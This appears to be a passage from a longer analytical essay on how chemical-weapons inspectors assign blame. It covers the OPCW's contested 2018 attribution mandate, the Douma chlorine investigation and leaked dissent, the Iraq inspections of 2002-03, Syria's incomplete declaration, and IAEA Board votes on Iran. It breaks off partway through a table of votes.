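In April 2014 the Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone was using toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria. Such missions customarily did not assign blame. UN investigators in the 1980s and Sellström's UN team in 2013 had worked under the same limit, according to Al-Bab's *Denying the obvious*. The Arms Control Association's *Collateral Damage* recounts that Sellström's team confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin in Ghouta, near Damascus, but did not say who was responsible.

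The limit had a practical advantage. The inspectors needed the Syrian government's agreement to work in the country, and the government was unlikely to welcome a mission that could accuse it. Even so, the government and its defenders routinely disputed the 17 reports the mission issued between June 2014 and March 2019.

In August 2015 the UN Security Council, including Russia, created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the people, groups or governments behind the chemical attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or thought likely. The resolution required Syria to give the new investigators full access to places, people and materials. The investigators first reviewed the mission's reports and corrected some of the findings, according to *Sanctioning Syria* (2021), an analysis on the disarmament blog The Trench.

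The Joint Investigative Mechanism assigned blame for six attacks. It blamed the Syrian government for one in 2014, two in 2015 and a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on April 4, 2017. It blamed the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held much of eastern Syria, for two attacks with sulfur mustard. The findings against the Islamic State are limited evidence of balance, because Western governments were also fighting the group and had no reason to protect it.

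Russia, Syria and Iran called the reports biased. *Chemical Weapons Attacks* (Meier, 2018) reports that in July 2017 the mechanism's head, Edmond Mulet, complained of heavy political pressure on the investigators. Russia vetoed an extension of the mandate on October 24, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out. It vetoed another extension in November, which ended the mechanism's work, and later blocked several attempts to restart attribution through the Security Council.

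This looks very much like obstruction on behalf of an ally. But Russia also proposed a replacement body that could work outside Syria, and Western governments did not support it. They may have expected a weaker investigation, or they may not have wanted to reopen findings they liked.

### The decision of June 27, 2018

Britain and its allies then turned to the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where no member has a veto. Britain and ten other members requested a special session in late May 2018, and more than 64 members agreed, which met the one-third requirement. Many governments that supported the British proposal openly described it as a response to the loss of the Joint Investigative Mechanism. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, had also called the lack of attribution a "major gap" (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*).

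The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), adopted by the Conference, treats Syria differently from other countries. The Secretariat must "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks there. It may investigate only attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission has found certain or likely and on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism did not report. The Secretariat reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and it must share its information with a separate UN body that prepares cases for war-crimes prosecutors.

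Other member states investigating a possible chemical attack on their own territory can ask the Director-General for experts to help identify those responsible. This suits a state in Britain's position after the Salisbury poisoning, but it does not help when a government gasses its own citizens, because that government will not ask for the experts.

Syria was the obvious place to start because most of the alleged attacks had taken place there, but a neutral rule would have required attribution wherever inspectors confirmed an attack. The compulsory part of the decision applies only to Syria, an adversary of the states that proposed it, as one would expect if the steering view were correct.

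Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment to the decision. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that none received more than 23 votes and that at least 76 states voted against each one, but it does not describe their contents. The British ambassador, Peter Wilson, said the Belarusian amendment would have "gutted" the decision and made it impossible to identify perpetrators, according to The National's *Chemical weapons watchdog gets authority to assign blame in toxic attacks*. TASS's *Five states to introduce amendments to draft giving OPCW accusatory powers* (2018) reported that Russia and China had drafted an alternative that would have expanded the OPCW's technical capabilities for investigating incidents and helping victims. They withdrew it in favor of a text from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after losing the main vote.

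The British proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. It would have failed if 18 of the abstaining states had voted no. Not all the opponents were aligned with Russia or Syria. India voted against all five amendments and then against the decision itself, which is hard to explain as loyalty to either side. South Africa, Botswana and the Philippines also voted no.

### The case that the decision was unlawful

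In *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (2020), the lawyer Alexander Orakhelashvili argues in detail against the decision. He starts from the principle that an international organization has only the powers that states delegated to it by treaty, so a vote that follows all the rules cannot supply a missing power. The International Court of Justice made this point in 1996, when it refused to give the World Health Organization an opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons because the question lay outside that organization's work. If Orakhelashvili is right, the 82 votes in 2018 could not authorize the OPCW to say who used chemical weapons.

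Orakhelashvili argues that verification checks whether a state has told the truth about the chemical weapons it holds, while attribution concerns what a state did in a particular conflict. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires verification to be as unintrusive as possible, which is hard to reconcile with a search for culprits. He adds that for decades the OPCW did not consider attribution essential, even after grave attacks such as those in Iraq in the early 1990s. That last point fails because the OPCW did not open until 1997.

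His argument about the OPCW's separate organs is more careful. He accepts that the convention describes the organization's tasks broadly, and that the Conference could arguably have set up its own attribution body. Instead it gave the job to the Secretariat, whose role he reads as preparing, assisting and advising. The convention requires the Secretariat to bring doubts about compliance to the Executive Council, but in 2018, he writes, the members reversed this by sending the question to the Secretariat.

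He also calls the mandate a "blank cheque". If the Secretariat wrongly accused a state, the Conference might need a two-thirds majority to correct the error, and the decision provides no impartial appeal. This is a good objection whether or not the decision was lawful, and it resembles the Global South's complaint that inspected states have little recourse.

Russia went further. The head of its delegation, Georgy Kalamanov (2018), said in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* that no part of the OPCW could assign blame unless the members first amended the convention. He argued that only the Security Council could coerce states, and that attribution was "one of the most important elements of that competency". Ecuador, which abstained, also thought that any decision that might amount to an amendment should be made by consensus.

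Under the convention, a single vote against an amendment defeats it. Russia's position that attribution required an amendment would therefore have given Syria a veto over an investigation of itself. This explains why the governments that wanted attribution never tried to amend the convention, though it does not make Russia's reading of the treaty wrong.

### The case that it was lawful

Supporters rely on the convention's purpose, which is to "exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons". Article I bans use as well as possession. The OPCW exists to verify compliance with the whole treaty, and Article VIII requires the Conference to review compliance and lets it decide "any questions, matters or issues" related to the convention. Üzümcü said shortly before the vote that there was "nothing in the Convention that precludes such a role".

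As an organization with delegated powers, the OPCW needs a grant of power to attribute attacks, not just the absence of a ban. Supporters can find one in the doctrine of implied powers, which lets an organization do what its stated tasks require even if its treaty does not mention the activity. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1962, when it accepted that peacekeeping costs were expenses of the United Nations although the UN Charter never mentions peacekeeping. Orakhelashvili accepts the precedent but thinks attribution is too unlike anything the OPCW has express authority to do.

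The convention's text seems to contradict his view that verification concerns only possession. Its verification annex already provides for investigations of alleged use, and Meier quotes the annex's reference to information "that might serve to identify the origin of any chemical weapons used". The 2018 decision cites this part of the annex and uses similar language when it requires the Secretariat to report information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons.

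Even if inspectors know where a weapon came from, they may not know who used it, since rebels could capture a government's shells. Meier thinks identifying perpetrators goes beyond collecting facts, because inspectors may now look for satellite images or military analysis specifically to name someone.

But the Conference cannot review compliance without knowing who used the weapon. Suppose inspectors prove that sarin killed people in a town where government troops were fighting rebels. Whether a member state broke the treaty depends on who released it. If the Secretariat is not allowed to investigate who did, the members will have to rely on accusations from national intelligence agencies, which a powerful state can influence more easily than the Secretariat's findings.

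Attribution can also reveal undeclared weapons. A state that fires sarin after claiming to have destroyed all its stocks has made a false declaration, so attribution would be relevant even under Orakhelashvili's narrow definition of verification. He objects that this assumes the state possessed the weapons, which verification is supposed to establish first. The inference from use to possession seems reasonable for sarin but is weaker for chlorine, which ordinary industry uses.

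Orakhelashvili himself quotes a clause under which the Secretariat performs functions "delegated to it by the Conference and the Executive Council". His best reply is that the Conference cannot delegate a power it lacks, but then the objection about the Secretariat depends on the earlier objection about the whole organization.

Russia's argument about the Security Council is the weakest of the objections. A finding that the Syrian air force dropped a bomb does not impose sanctions or authorize the use of force. Even Orakhelashvili concedes that establishing responsibility is not in itself enforcement, and so does not inherently belong to the Security Council. His narrower objection is that OPCW investigators, unlike the Joint Investigative Mechanism, would have no binding right of access. Their work might be less effective as a result, but it would still be legal.

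Findings can still have serious consequences. France, Britain and the United States bombed Syria a week after the alleged attack on Douma in April 2018, without waiting for an international finding. Meier expected that attribution by the OPCW could increase the pressure on Germany to join in military action. Russia therefore had reason to fear that the new power would help its adversaries justify force, though this argument is more about politics than about the convention.

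The legal dispute is over whether finding out who used a weapon is part of reviewing compliance or a separate function. If it is part of reviewing compliance, which the annex makes the more persuasive reading, the Conference could give the work to the Secretariat without an amendment. It is less clear that the Secretariat may name a culprit itself, when it could have given its evidence to the Executive Council and let governments draw the conclusion. The convention allows members to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, with the UN General Assembly's approval, but they settled the matter by voting.

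Even if the decision was lawful, it could still have damaged the OPCW. Matt Cannock of Amnesty International, which welcomed the new power, warned that using the OPCW to get around the Security Council would inevitably make the OPCW more political. In *International Justice Trends in Microcosm at the OPCW*, Cannock (2018) found it ironic that three permanent members preferred this to reforming the veto. He also noted that nearly all the states that had requested the session had recently opposed making the use of anti-personnel landmines a specific war crime. This double standard does not make the accusations against Syria less likely to be true.

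### The Investigation and Identification Team

Fernando Arias, who succeeded Üzümcü in July 2018, created the Investigation and Identification Team to carry out the Syrian part of the decision. According to Sanders-Zakre, the team consisted of a head of investigations and a few investigators and analysts, and it reported directly to Arias. It therefore did not have to clear its conclusions with other departments, but its findings went first to the official most exposed to political pressure.

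The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which allows more doubt than a criminal court would. *Strengthening Global Regimes* (2020), a report from the Swedish research institute SIPRI, gives the same standard for the Fact-Finding Mission. A finding that meets this standard can justify diplomatic pressure and give prosecutors a place to start, but it would not be enough for a criminal conviction.

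Syria refused to deal with the team, much as Orakhelashvili had feared. The investigators had to rely on witnesses, images, expert advice and samples that others had collected. Their first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in one week of March 2017. This was the first time the Secretariat had formally accused a member of breaking the ban on using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

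The second report, in April 2021, blamed the air force for an attack on Saraqib in February 2018. The third, in January 2023, blamed it for the attack on Douma. The fourth, in February 2024, blamed the Islamic State for a mustard attack on Marea in September 2015. The team's right to reach the disputed conclusions is a separate question from whether they were correct.

### The fight over money

The opponents' next chance to stop attribution was the budget. The OPCW had usually adopted its budget by consensus, but in October the Executive Council fell one vote short of approving the draft, and The Moscow Times (2018) reported that the Conference was voting on a budget for the first time that November. Iran and Russia proposed amendments that would have removed most of the money for attribution. China and Russia asked for a working group to review how the Secretariat was carrying out the June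 decision, saying they only wanted to resolve differences over implementation. Most of the states that spoke thought the working group would undermine the decision.

| Date | Organ | Question | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Conference | Power to identify perpetrators | 82 | 24 | 26 | Passed |
| October 2018 | Council | Draft budget for 2019 | 27 | 5 | 8 | Failed |
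| November 2018 | Council | Paying for attribution from a 2016 surplus | 29 | 3 | 7 | Passed |
| November 2018 | Conference | Chinese and Russian working group | 30 | 82 | 31 | Failed |
| November 2018 | Conference | Budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 | 18 | Passed |
| April 2021 | Conference | Suspending Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | Passed |

The budget won more support than the June decision had, but not necessarily because attribution had become more popular. A government could dislike the new power and still vote for the budget so that the OPCW could pay its staff. Some governments voted no for reasons unrelated to attribution, such as disappointment with the money for international cooperation.

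The regular budget did not cover about €1.3 million of the team's costs for 2019, which had to come from voluntary contributions. In November 2018 Britain pledged £1 million for the investigations, Sweden two million kronor and Denmark €80,000, together worth roughly €1.4 million. All three had voted for attribution, and Britain had proposed it. None of them is known to have asked for a particular finding. Even so, Britain was helping to pay for investigations of attacks by a government it had already accused, which gave Syria and Russia an easy objection that full funding from compulsory dues would have avoided.

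### Syria's vote and Russia's seat

In July 2020 the Executive Council accepted the team's first report and gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and any chemical weapons it still had. Syria had always denied using such weapons, so complying would have meant admitting to years of lying. It did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote in both bodies, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office. Members had never before used the convention's provision for sanctions.

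The Trench compared this vote with the one in June 2018 and found that no state had switched from yes to no. Botswana and the Philippines went from no to yes, and eight other states that had opposed attribution, including India and South Africa, abstained. Argentina, Brazil and five other states moved from abstention to yes. But Mexico, Nigeria and four other former supporters abstained, and the number of African abstentions rose from 7 to 16.

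The Trench concludes that a majority in every region supported the sanctions, but this is true only of the votes cast. In Africa, 11 of 52 members voted yes, and overall 87 did, fewer than half of all members. Opposition had clearly shrunk, and the team's reports may have persuaded some governments. But the two votes were on different questions, and a government could consistently believe that the Conference had exceeded its powers in 2018 and that Syria was guilty.

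Russia lost its seat on the Council in 2023 and has not won it back. If a supporter of attribution had held that seat in October 2018, the draft budget would have passed. Russia still addresses the Council. Its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the 110th session that any attribution "goes beyond the mandate of the Convention", according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons*.

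### Attribution since Assad's fall

The 2018 decision set no expiry date for the mandate, which continued after Assad's overthrow in December 2024. In 2023 the Conference had again commended the team's work (OPCW, 2023). The Office of Special Missions now handles attribution, and Syria's new government is cooperating with the OPCW, which restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026. Investigators who once had to work from outside the country may now be able to question officials and look for records there, so the old objection about access is much weaker in Syria's case.

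The dispute has shifted to whether attribution should extend beyond Syria. Tarabrin also said that the 2018 decision concerned only Syria. The duty to identify perpetrators does apply only to Syria, but the decision also offers help to any member that investigates an attack on its territory. Ukraine could accept that offer, and Russia would then be the likely suspect.

Russia complains that the Director-General, Arias, created the new office without consulting the members. The 2018 decision gives this some support, because it invited him to bring proposals for expert arrangements to the Conference. Arias did so that November, and the members rejected the review that China and Russia wanted. This may not have settled the terms of a permanent office. The members can cut the office's funding when they vote on the budget, but that is a clumsy way to decide what it may investigate. For now, unpaid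 dues are probably a bigger constraint than the legal dispute.

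## Did the disputed findings turn out to be right?

When a government falls or its country is occupied, people can sometimes search its bases and check the inspectors' reports against what it was hiding. If powerful members had steered the inspectors into error, the mistakes should tend to match what those members wanted to hear.

Even if every reported violation proved real, member states could still have influenced which countries were inspected. If ten states are cheating, five of them friends of a powerful member and five its rivals, inspectors who visit only the rivals will report five real violations and miss the other five. Later discoveries can show whether inspectors reported violations that never happened, but not whether they chose their targets fairly. Those discoveries are also often made by enemies of the accused government, so it matters whether they found what they hoped to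 find.

### Iraq, 2002–03

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after nearly four years away. The IAEA, under ElBaradei, dealt with nuclear questions, while a UN commission called UNMOVIC, under his IAEA predecessor Hans Blix, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles. They worked under the threat of an American invasion, in a country that distrusted them partly because Western intelligence services had exploited the inspections of the 1990s.

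The United States said Iraq was trying to buy thousands of aluminum tubes for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to artillery rockets. Powell told the Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq had specified the tubes more precisely than rockets required. IAEA inspectors studied Iraq's rocket designs and purchase records and found that Iraqi engineers had been copying an 81-millimeter rocket for years, tightening the specifications after failures. On March 7 ElBaradei reported that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges.

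ElBaradei rejected the Niger uranium documents in the same speech. The United States had given the IAEA copies only in February. The forgery was crude, with one letter dated 2000 bearing the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On March 16, days before the invasion began, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television, "I think Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong."

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991 and that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. It found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. These conclusions are especially credible because the government that ran the search would have preferred different ones. A British inquiry that year still defended separate intelligence that Iraq had looked for uranium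 in Africa, but the documents were still forgeries.

UNMOVIC's record is more mixed. In February 2003 Blix told the Security Council that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, but that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". He also doubted Powell's interpretation of satellite photographs of a munitions depot, saying the activity there might have been routine. But in a review of open questions the next month, UNMOVIC stated a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 liters of anthrax.

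The Survey Group found no stockpiles, only munitions from before 1991. Iraqi scientists told it that they had poured out anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had been afraid to admit it. UNMOVIC's presumption that Iraq still had anthrax was therefore wrong in the way Washington wanted, although Iraq's concealment is enough to explain the mistake without American pressure. Blix later wrote that he had suspected Iraq of keeping banned weapons. Except on the anthrax, he still told the Council only what the evidence supported.

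When the inspectors had enough evidence to settle a question, they contradicted the United States and were right. American pressure influenced where they looked more than what they concluded. Washington was largely responsible for putting Iraq at the top of the Security Council's agenda.

### Douma: the first report and the leaks

On the evening of April 7, 2018, during a Syrian offensive against the rebel-held town of Douma, dozens of people died in an apartment building with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof. Witnesses found a similar cylinder on a bed in another building, which had been empty. The rebels negotiated their surrender the next morning. Syria and Russia said rebels and rescue workers had staged a chemical attack with Western support.

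According to the OPCW (2023), its Fact-Finding Mission reached the two buildings at least two weeks after the attack, when Russian military police were in charge of security there. In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. It judged that the chemical was "likely molecular chlorine" (chlorine gas) and that the cylinders were a "possible" source. It did not report finding any nerve agent.

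In May 2019 a group of British academics published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector and engineer. Henderson had compared the damage to the cylinders with the damage to the buildings and thought both cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. He also thought an explosive shell could have made the hole in the roof. Since the rebels controlled Douma at the time, his assessment suggested that the scene had been staged.

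WikiLeaks released internal emails and documents later that year. In one email from June 2018, Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the mission, protested that an edited draft of its interim report overstated the evidence for chlorine and left out how little of the chlorinated compounds the laboratories had found. According to leaked minutes from the same month, toxicologists told OPCW staff that the victims' symptoms did not match chlorine. In another email, a senior official ordered staff to remove Henderson's assessment and "all traces" of it from the archive.

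One accusation was that American officials pressured the team directly. The journalist Jonathan Steele reported an inspector's account that, in July 2018, American officials met members of the team at the OPCW and told them emphatically that Syria was responsible. If the account is accurate, the officials were trying to steer the investigation. But the interim report released two days later did not adopt their conclusion. It said only that laboratories had found various chlorinated organic chemicals, which was closer to what Whelan wanted.

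The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry into the leak, and its investigators reported in February 2020 that Henderson and Whelan had breached confidentiality. Arias said that Henderson had not been a member of the mission and had written his assessment without all the evidence, and that Whelan had left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis was done. He said they were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Henderson disputed this account of his role. The inquiry was about who had leaked documents, so it could not settle how the cylinders had reached the buildings.

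In October 2020 Russia, as president of the Security Council, invited Bustani, a former head of the OPCW, to speak about Douma. Western members objected that he had left the organization years before the attack and had no direct knowledge of it. China and South Africa joined Russia in voting to hear him, while six members voted against and six abstained. The Russian ambassador then read out Bustani's statement, which urged the OPCW to let the dissenting inspectors present their evidence. The Western objection was reasonable, but hearing him would have done these governments very little harm, and refusing made them look afraid of what he might say.

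### Douma: the attribution report of 2023

The Investigation and Identification Team spent two years on the case before blaming the Syrian air force. It drew on 66 witness statements, 70 samples and ten outside experts, but Syria never let it into Douma. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that an airstrike had destroyed both cylinders, which Syria had been storing for its own investigation. Syria never shared the results. When the team asked Russia for concrete information, Russia replied that the attribution mandate was unlawful and sent no evidence.

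The chemical argument depends on traces that chlorine gas leaves in materials such as concrete and wood. The gas itself disappears within hours, but it attaches chlorine atoms to compounds called phenols in these materials. Bleach can attach up to three. Adding a fourth, which makes tetrachlorophenol, takes chlorine gas at a high concentration, according to the team's chemist. Laboratories found tetrachlorophenol in concrete from the room under the roof cylinder, and in a pillow cover and wall paint near the cylinder on the bed. A sample from across the street contained only phenols with one or two chlorine atoms. Pesticides can contain tetrachlorophenol too, but only alongside a related compound, which the laboratories did not find.

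The concrete is weaker evidence than it seems, because a third party collected it on April 8, before the inspectors arrived. The team could reconstruct its custody, but a skeptic might still discount it. The OPCW's own inspectors collected the pillow cover, the paint, and conifer wood from both buildings. The wood contained two chlorinated compounds that together point to chlorine gas. Nobody had published on this combination by April 2018, so someone staging the attack could hardly have known to fake it. But the OPCW was also relying on a marker that scientists had come to understand through its own Douma investigation.

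The team also tested Whelan's point about small amounts. A laboratory exposed pieces of the wood to concentrated chlorine and measured how much more trichlorophenol they could form. Before this treatment, the most exposed samples already had about a fifth of the level they reached in the laboratory, while the least exposed had about a hundredth. A small amount of trichlorophenol does not mean little exposure if the wood could never have formed much.

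The distribution of deaths had puzzled many skeptics, because people can smell chlorine and usually try to get away from it. Two computer models of the building suggested that the gas made escape from the third floor almost impossible after 20 seconds and from the second after a minute. Many residents had been sheltering from bombs in the basement, and following the usual advice to climb in a chemical attack led them toward the gas. A toxicologist who had not worked on the case before found the accounts of 55 people consistent with a rapid release of chlorine. This only partly answers the toxicologists of June 2018, because none of the symptoms is exclusive to chlorine, as the team acknowledged.

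The chemistry and the models do not establish how the cylinders got there. Somebody could have carried full cylinders upstairs and opened them, which would also explain the frost visible on the roof cylinder in a video from an hour after the attack. For this question the team relied on physical damage:

- Square dents on the roof cylinder matched a metal mesh beside it, as if the cylinder had struck the mesh at speed.
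- The valve had broken off, which is hard to explain if somebody had unscrewed it.
- The walls lacked the fragment marks of an explosion at the hole, contrary to Henderson's idea of a shell.
- Both cylinders had steel frames with fins and wheels, of a kind that investigators had seen at earlier attacks, including one in Saraqib two months before.

The experts also ran drop tests and simulated almost 80,000 trajectories. They concluded that at least one Syrian helicopter from Dumayr airbase had dropped both cylinders.

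Critics can answer some of this. Between April 8 and April 21, somebody rotated the roof cylinder and removed most of its frame. The team considered the changes immaterial and worked partly from early photographs, but the scene was no longer intact when inspectors measured it. And the frames are good evidence only if the OPCW was right about the earlier attacks, which Syria also denied. In *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, Robinson calls the 2023 report another attempt to cover up the truth and relies on a technical review by the Berlin Group 21, a group of critics that includes Bustani.

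The staging theory has larger gaps. Stagers using bleach would have had to apply different strengths in different places without knowing where inspectors would take samples. The stiffness of the 43 bodies suggested that the victims had died no more than about 16 hours earlier. They could have died elsewhere that day and been brought in, but this is unlikely because the bodies had no visible wounds, despite heavy bombing that day. Neither Syria nor Russia produced concrete evidence for the staging they alleged.

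The rebels surrendered within hours of the attack, and people who knew about the negotiations told the team that the attack and threats of further shelling had played a key part. This is evidence against Russia and Syria, who also argued that a chemical attack would have been militarily pointless.

The published evidence favors the OPCW's conclusion, though it supports the use of chlorine more clearly than it supports the claim that a helicopter dropped the cylinders. The critics' best point is about procedure, since the Secretariat never let the two inspectors argue their case to independent engineers and toxicologists. When an official deletes a dissenting assessment, people have good reason to wonder what else is missing, even if the assessment was wrong. Nobody can examine the cylinders again, and no later discovery has confirmed or refuted the finding, though witnesses and Syrian military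 records still might.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Inspectors have had much better access to the rest of Syria's chemical weapons program since Assad fell. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of everything it had declared, including 27 production facilities. But the Secretariat suspected that the declaration was incomplete. It reported 26 unresolved issues from 2014 onward and had settled only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the Secretariat had information about more than 100 others that may have been part of the program.

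Russia considered the open file on Syria's declaration an excuse to keep the country under pressure. The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026) reports that Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, accused the Secretariat of dragging the process out for more than a decade. If the Secretariat had given in and closed the file, it would have endorsed a false declaration.

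In May 2026 inspectors visited undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria with the new government's help. They found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The rockets included the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical for making nerve agents.

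The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, its first such verification in Syria since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that all 42 came from the May discovery. *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (Reuters, 2026) identifies them as category three weapons, meaning unfilled munitions and related equipment. The convention also bans munitions designed to carry toxic chemicals, so Syria should have declared these bombs years earlier even though they were empty.

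Russia still disputes who owned the finds. Its representative told the Security Council in September that armed groups had repeatedly held large parts of Syria, and that the Islamic State knew how to make chemical weapons, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Weapons made by rebels would not show that Assad lied. The Islamic State did use mustard gas, but rebels had little use for aerial bombs and are an unlikely explanation for a whole program with its own production facility. The new government has an interest in blaming Assad, but the OPCW's inspectors saw the weapons for themselves. Publishing some of the captured documents would help settle the remaining dispute.

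Responsibility for a particular attack is much harder to establish than ownership of the weapons. The American representative told the Council that the empty bombs and rockets resembled those that struck Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and Ghouta in 2013. Finding them in the government's stocks makes its responsibility for those two sarin attacks more likely, but does not show who gave the order or fired the weapons. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, goes further, treating hexamine, a chemical that inspectors also found in May, as a technical signature linking Assad's forces to the attacks on Ghouta and Ltamenah. But hexamine has other uses. The Fact-Finding Mission found it in a warehouse in Douma in 2018 and concluded that somebody had been making explosives there. None of this bears directly on the Douma attack, which involved chlorine.

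The full extent of Syria's chemical weapons program is still unknown. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said he did not expect a completely accurate declaration. Israeli airstrikes have made the search harder, and inspectors had to leave the country in March because of the regional war. In early November, they found what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

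### Which way the errors and the pressure ran

| Finding | Inspectors' conclusion | Pressure | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's aluminum tubes | Probably for rockets | The United States wanted them linked to a nuclear program | The tubes were for rockets |
| Niger documents | Not authentic | Washington had relied on the uranium story | No purchase took place |
| Iraq's stockpiles | Unaccounted for, possibly still there | The United States insisted they existed, and Iraq denied it | Only old leftovers |
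| Douma | Chlorine, dropped by a Syrian helicopter | Western governments blamed Syria, while Syria and Russia alleged staging | None that settles it |
| Syria's declaration | Incomplete | Syria and Russia wanted the file closed | Undeclared weapons and a production facility |

Inspectors resisted pressure from the United States to find Iraq in violation and from Russia and Syria to clear the Syrian government. Their one clear error, UNMOVIC's presumption about anthrax, favored the United States, but a single hedged mistake is weak evidence that a member state dictated the findings. The cases of the aluminum tubes and the Niger documents are stronger evidence that members did not steer the findings, because inspectors contradicted the United States when it cared most about the result. Syria's declaration fits the view that states obstruct inspectors almost exactly, since the gaps that inspectors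 recorded under Assad turned out to hide real weapons.

Neither country's case shows how inspectors would treat a government friendly to the United States if it were cheating. Syria's new government provides a partial test, because the United States and Britain support its work with the OPCW. The Secretariat has not been lenient with it. In May 2026 the Secretariat kept all 19 issues open and reported that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area. The Syrian army was investigating the disappearance.

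The members were more generous. Their 2021 decision required Syria to resolve every outstanding issue before recovering its rights, but in November 2025 they authorized the Executive Council to restore those rights in light of "any progress made". The Council did so by consensus in July, and Russia welcomed the decision. Assad would probably not have received such terms, but he also had not let inspectors search his bases. Still, the members could restore Syria's rights without the Secretariat having to call Syria's declaration complete.

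## Do votes on the IAEA Board follow the evidence or alliances?

A report from IAEA inspectors has little legal effect until the 35 governments on the Board of Governors act on it. For most of the agency's history, they preferred to negotiate until nobody objected and then adopt a text without a vote. There were exceptions, as in 1993, when China and Libya voted against reporting North Korea to the Security Council. But the Board adopted seven resolutions on Iran by consensus between September 2003 and August 2005.

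In Iran's case, the evidence justified a finding of non-compliance, but diplomacy determined when the Board made it. In November 2003 the secretariat reported that Iran had concealed enrichment and plutonium experiments for years, and Iran had admitted much of this. The Board, acting by consensus, "strongly deplored" the breaches but did not call them non-compliance, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran to get it to suspend enrichment. The Board made the finding only in September 2005, after Iran had restarted uranium conversion and the talks had broken down. By then the main breaches had been public for almost two years.

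### What a finding and a report each do

A non-compliance finding carries no automatic penalty, but a report to the Security Council can lead to sanctions. In 2006, after a report from the Board, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran refused.

The IAEA Statute says the Board "shall" report non-compliance but sets no deadline. The Board reported Iran a little over four months after the first finding of non-compliance and fifteen months after the second. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2026), by the sponsors of the second report, calls reporting a "mandatory obligation" and then lists the meetings at which the Board put it off to give Iran more time. A duty that the Board can postpone for over a year is close to optional. The Statute leaves choices such as waiting for diplomacy to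 governments, but this also gives them something to bargain with.

The Board can also report a state without proving a breach. In its resolution of June 12, 2025, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it found Iran in non-compliance and also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the second finding alone is enough for a report, so a state cannot avoid one by keeping inspectors from gathering proof.

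The IAEA Board made its recent finding against Iran in June 2025, when its resolution "finds" that Iran's failures since 2019 constitute non-compliance. The June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (IAEA, 2026), only "recalls" this, as did a resolution from November 2025 (IAEA, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the finding to June 2026 and treats it as a response to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into bombed sites.

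The Board made the finding one day before Israel began bombing Iran. Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, said in September 2026 that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). That is a serious argument about the loss of access since then, but it cannot explain why Iran had failed for six years to account for uranium traces at undeclared sites.

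### Fourteen votes on Iran

The votes below are the main ones since consensus broke down. If a count totals less than 35, some members were absent or had lost their vote over unpaid dues.

| Date | For–against–abstained | Opposed | What the secretariat had just reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2005 (finding) | 22–1–12 | Venezuela | Important questions about enrichment still open after more than two years |
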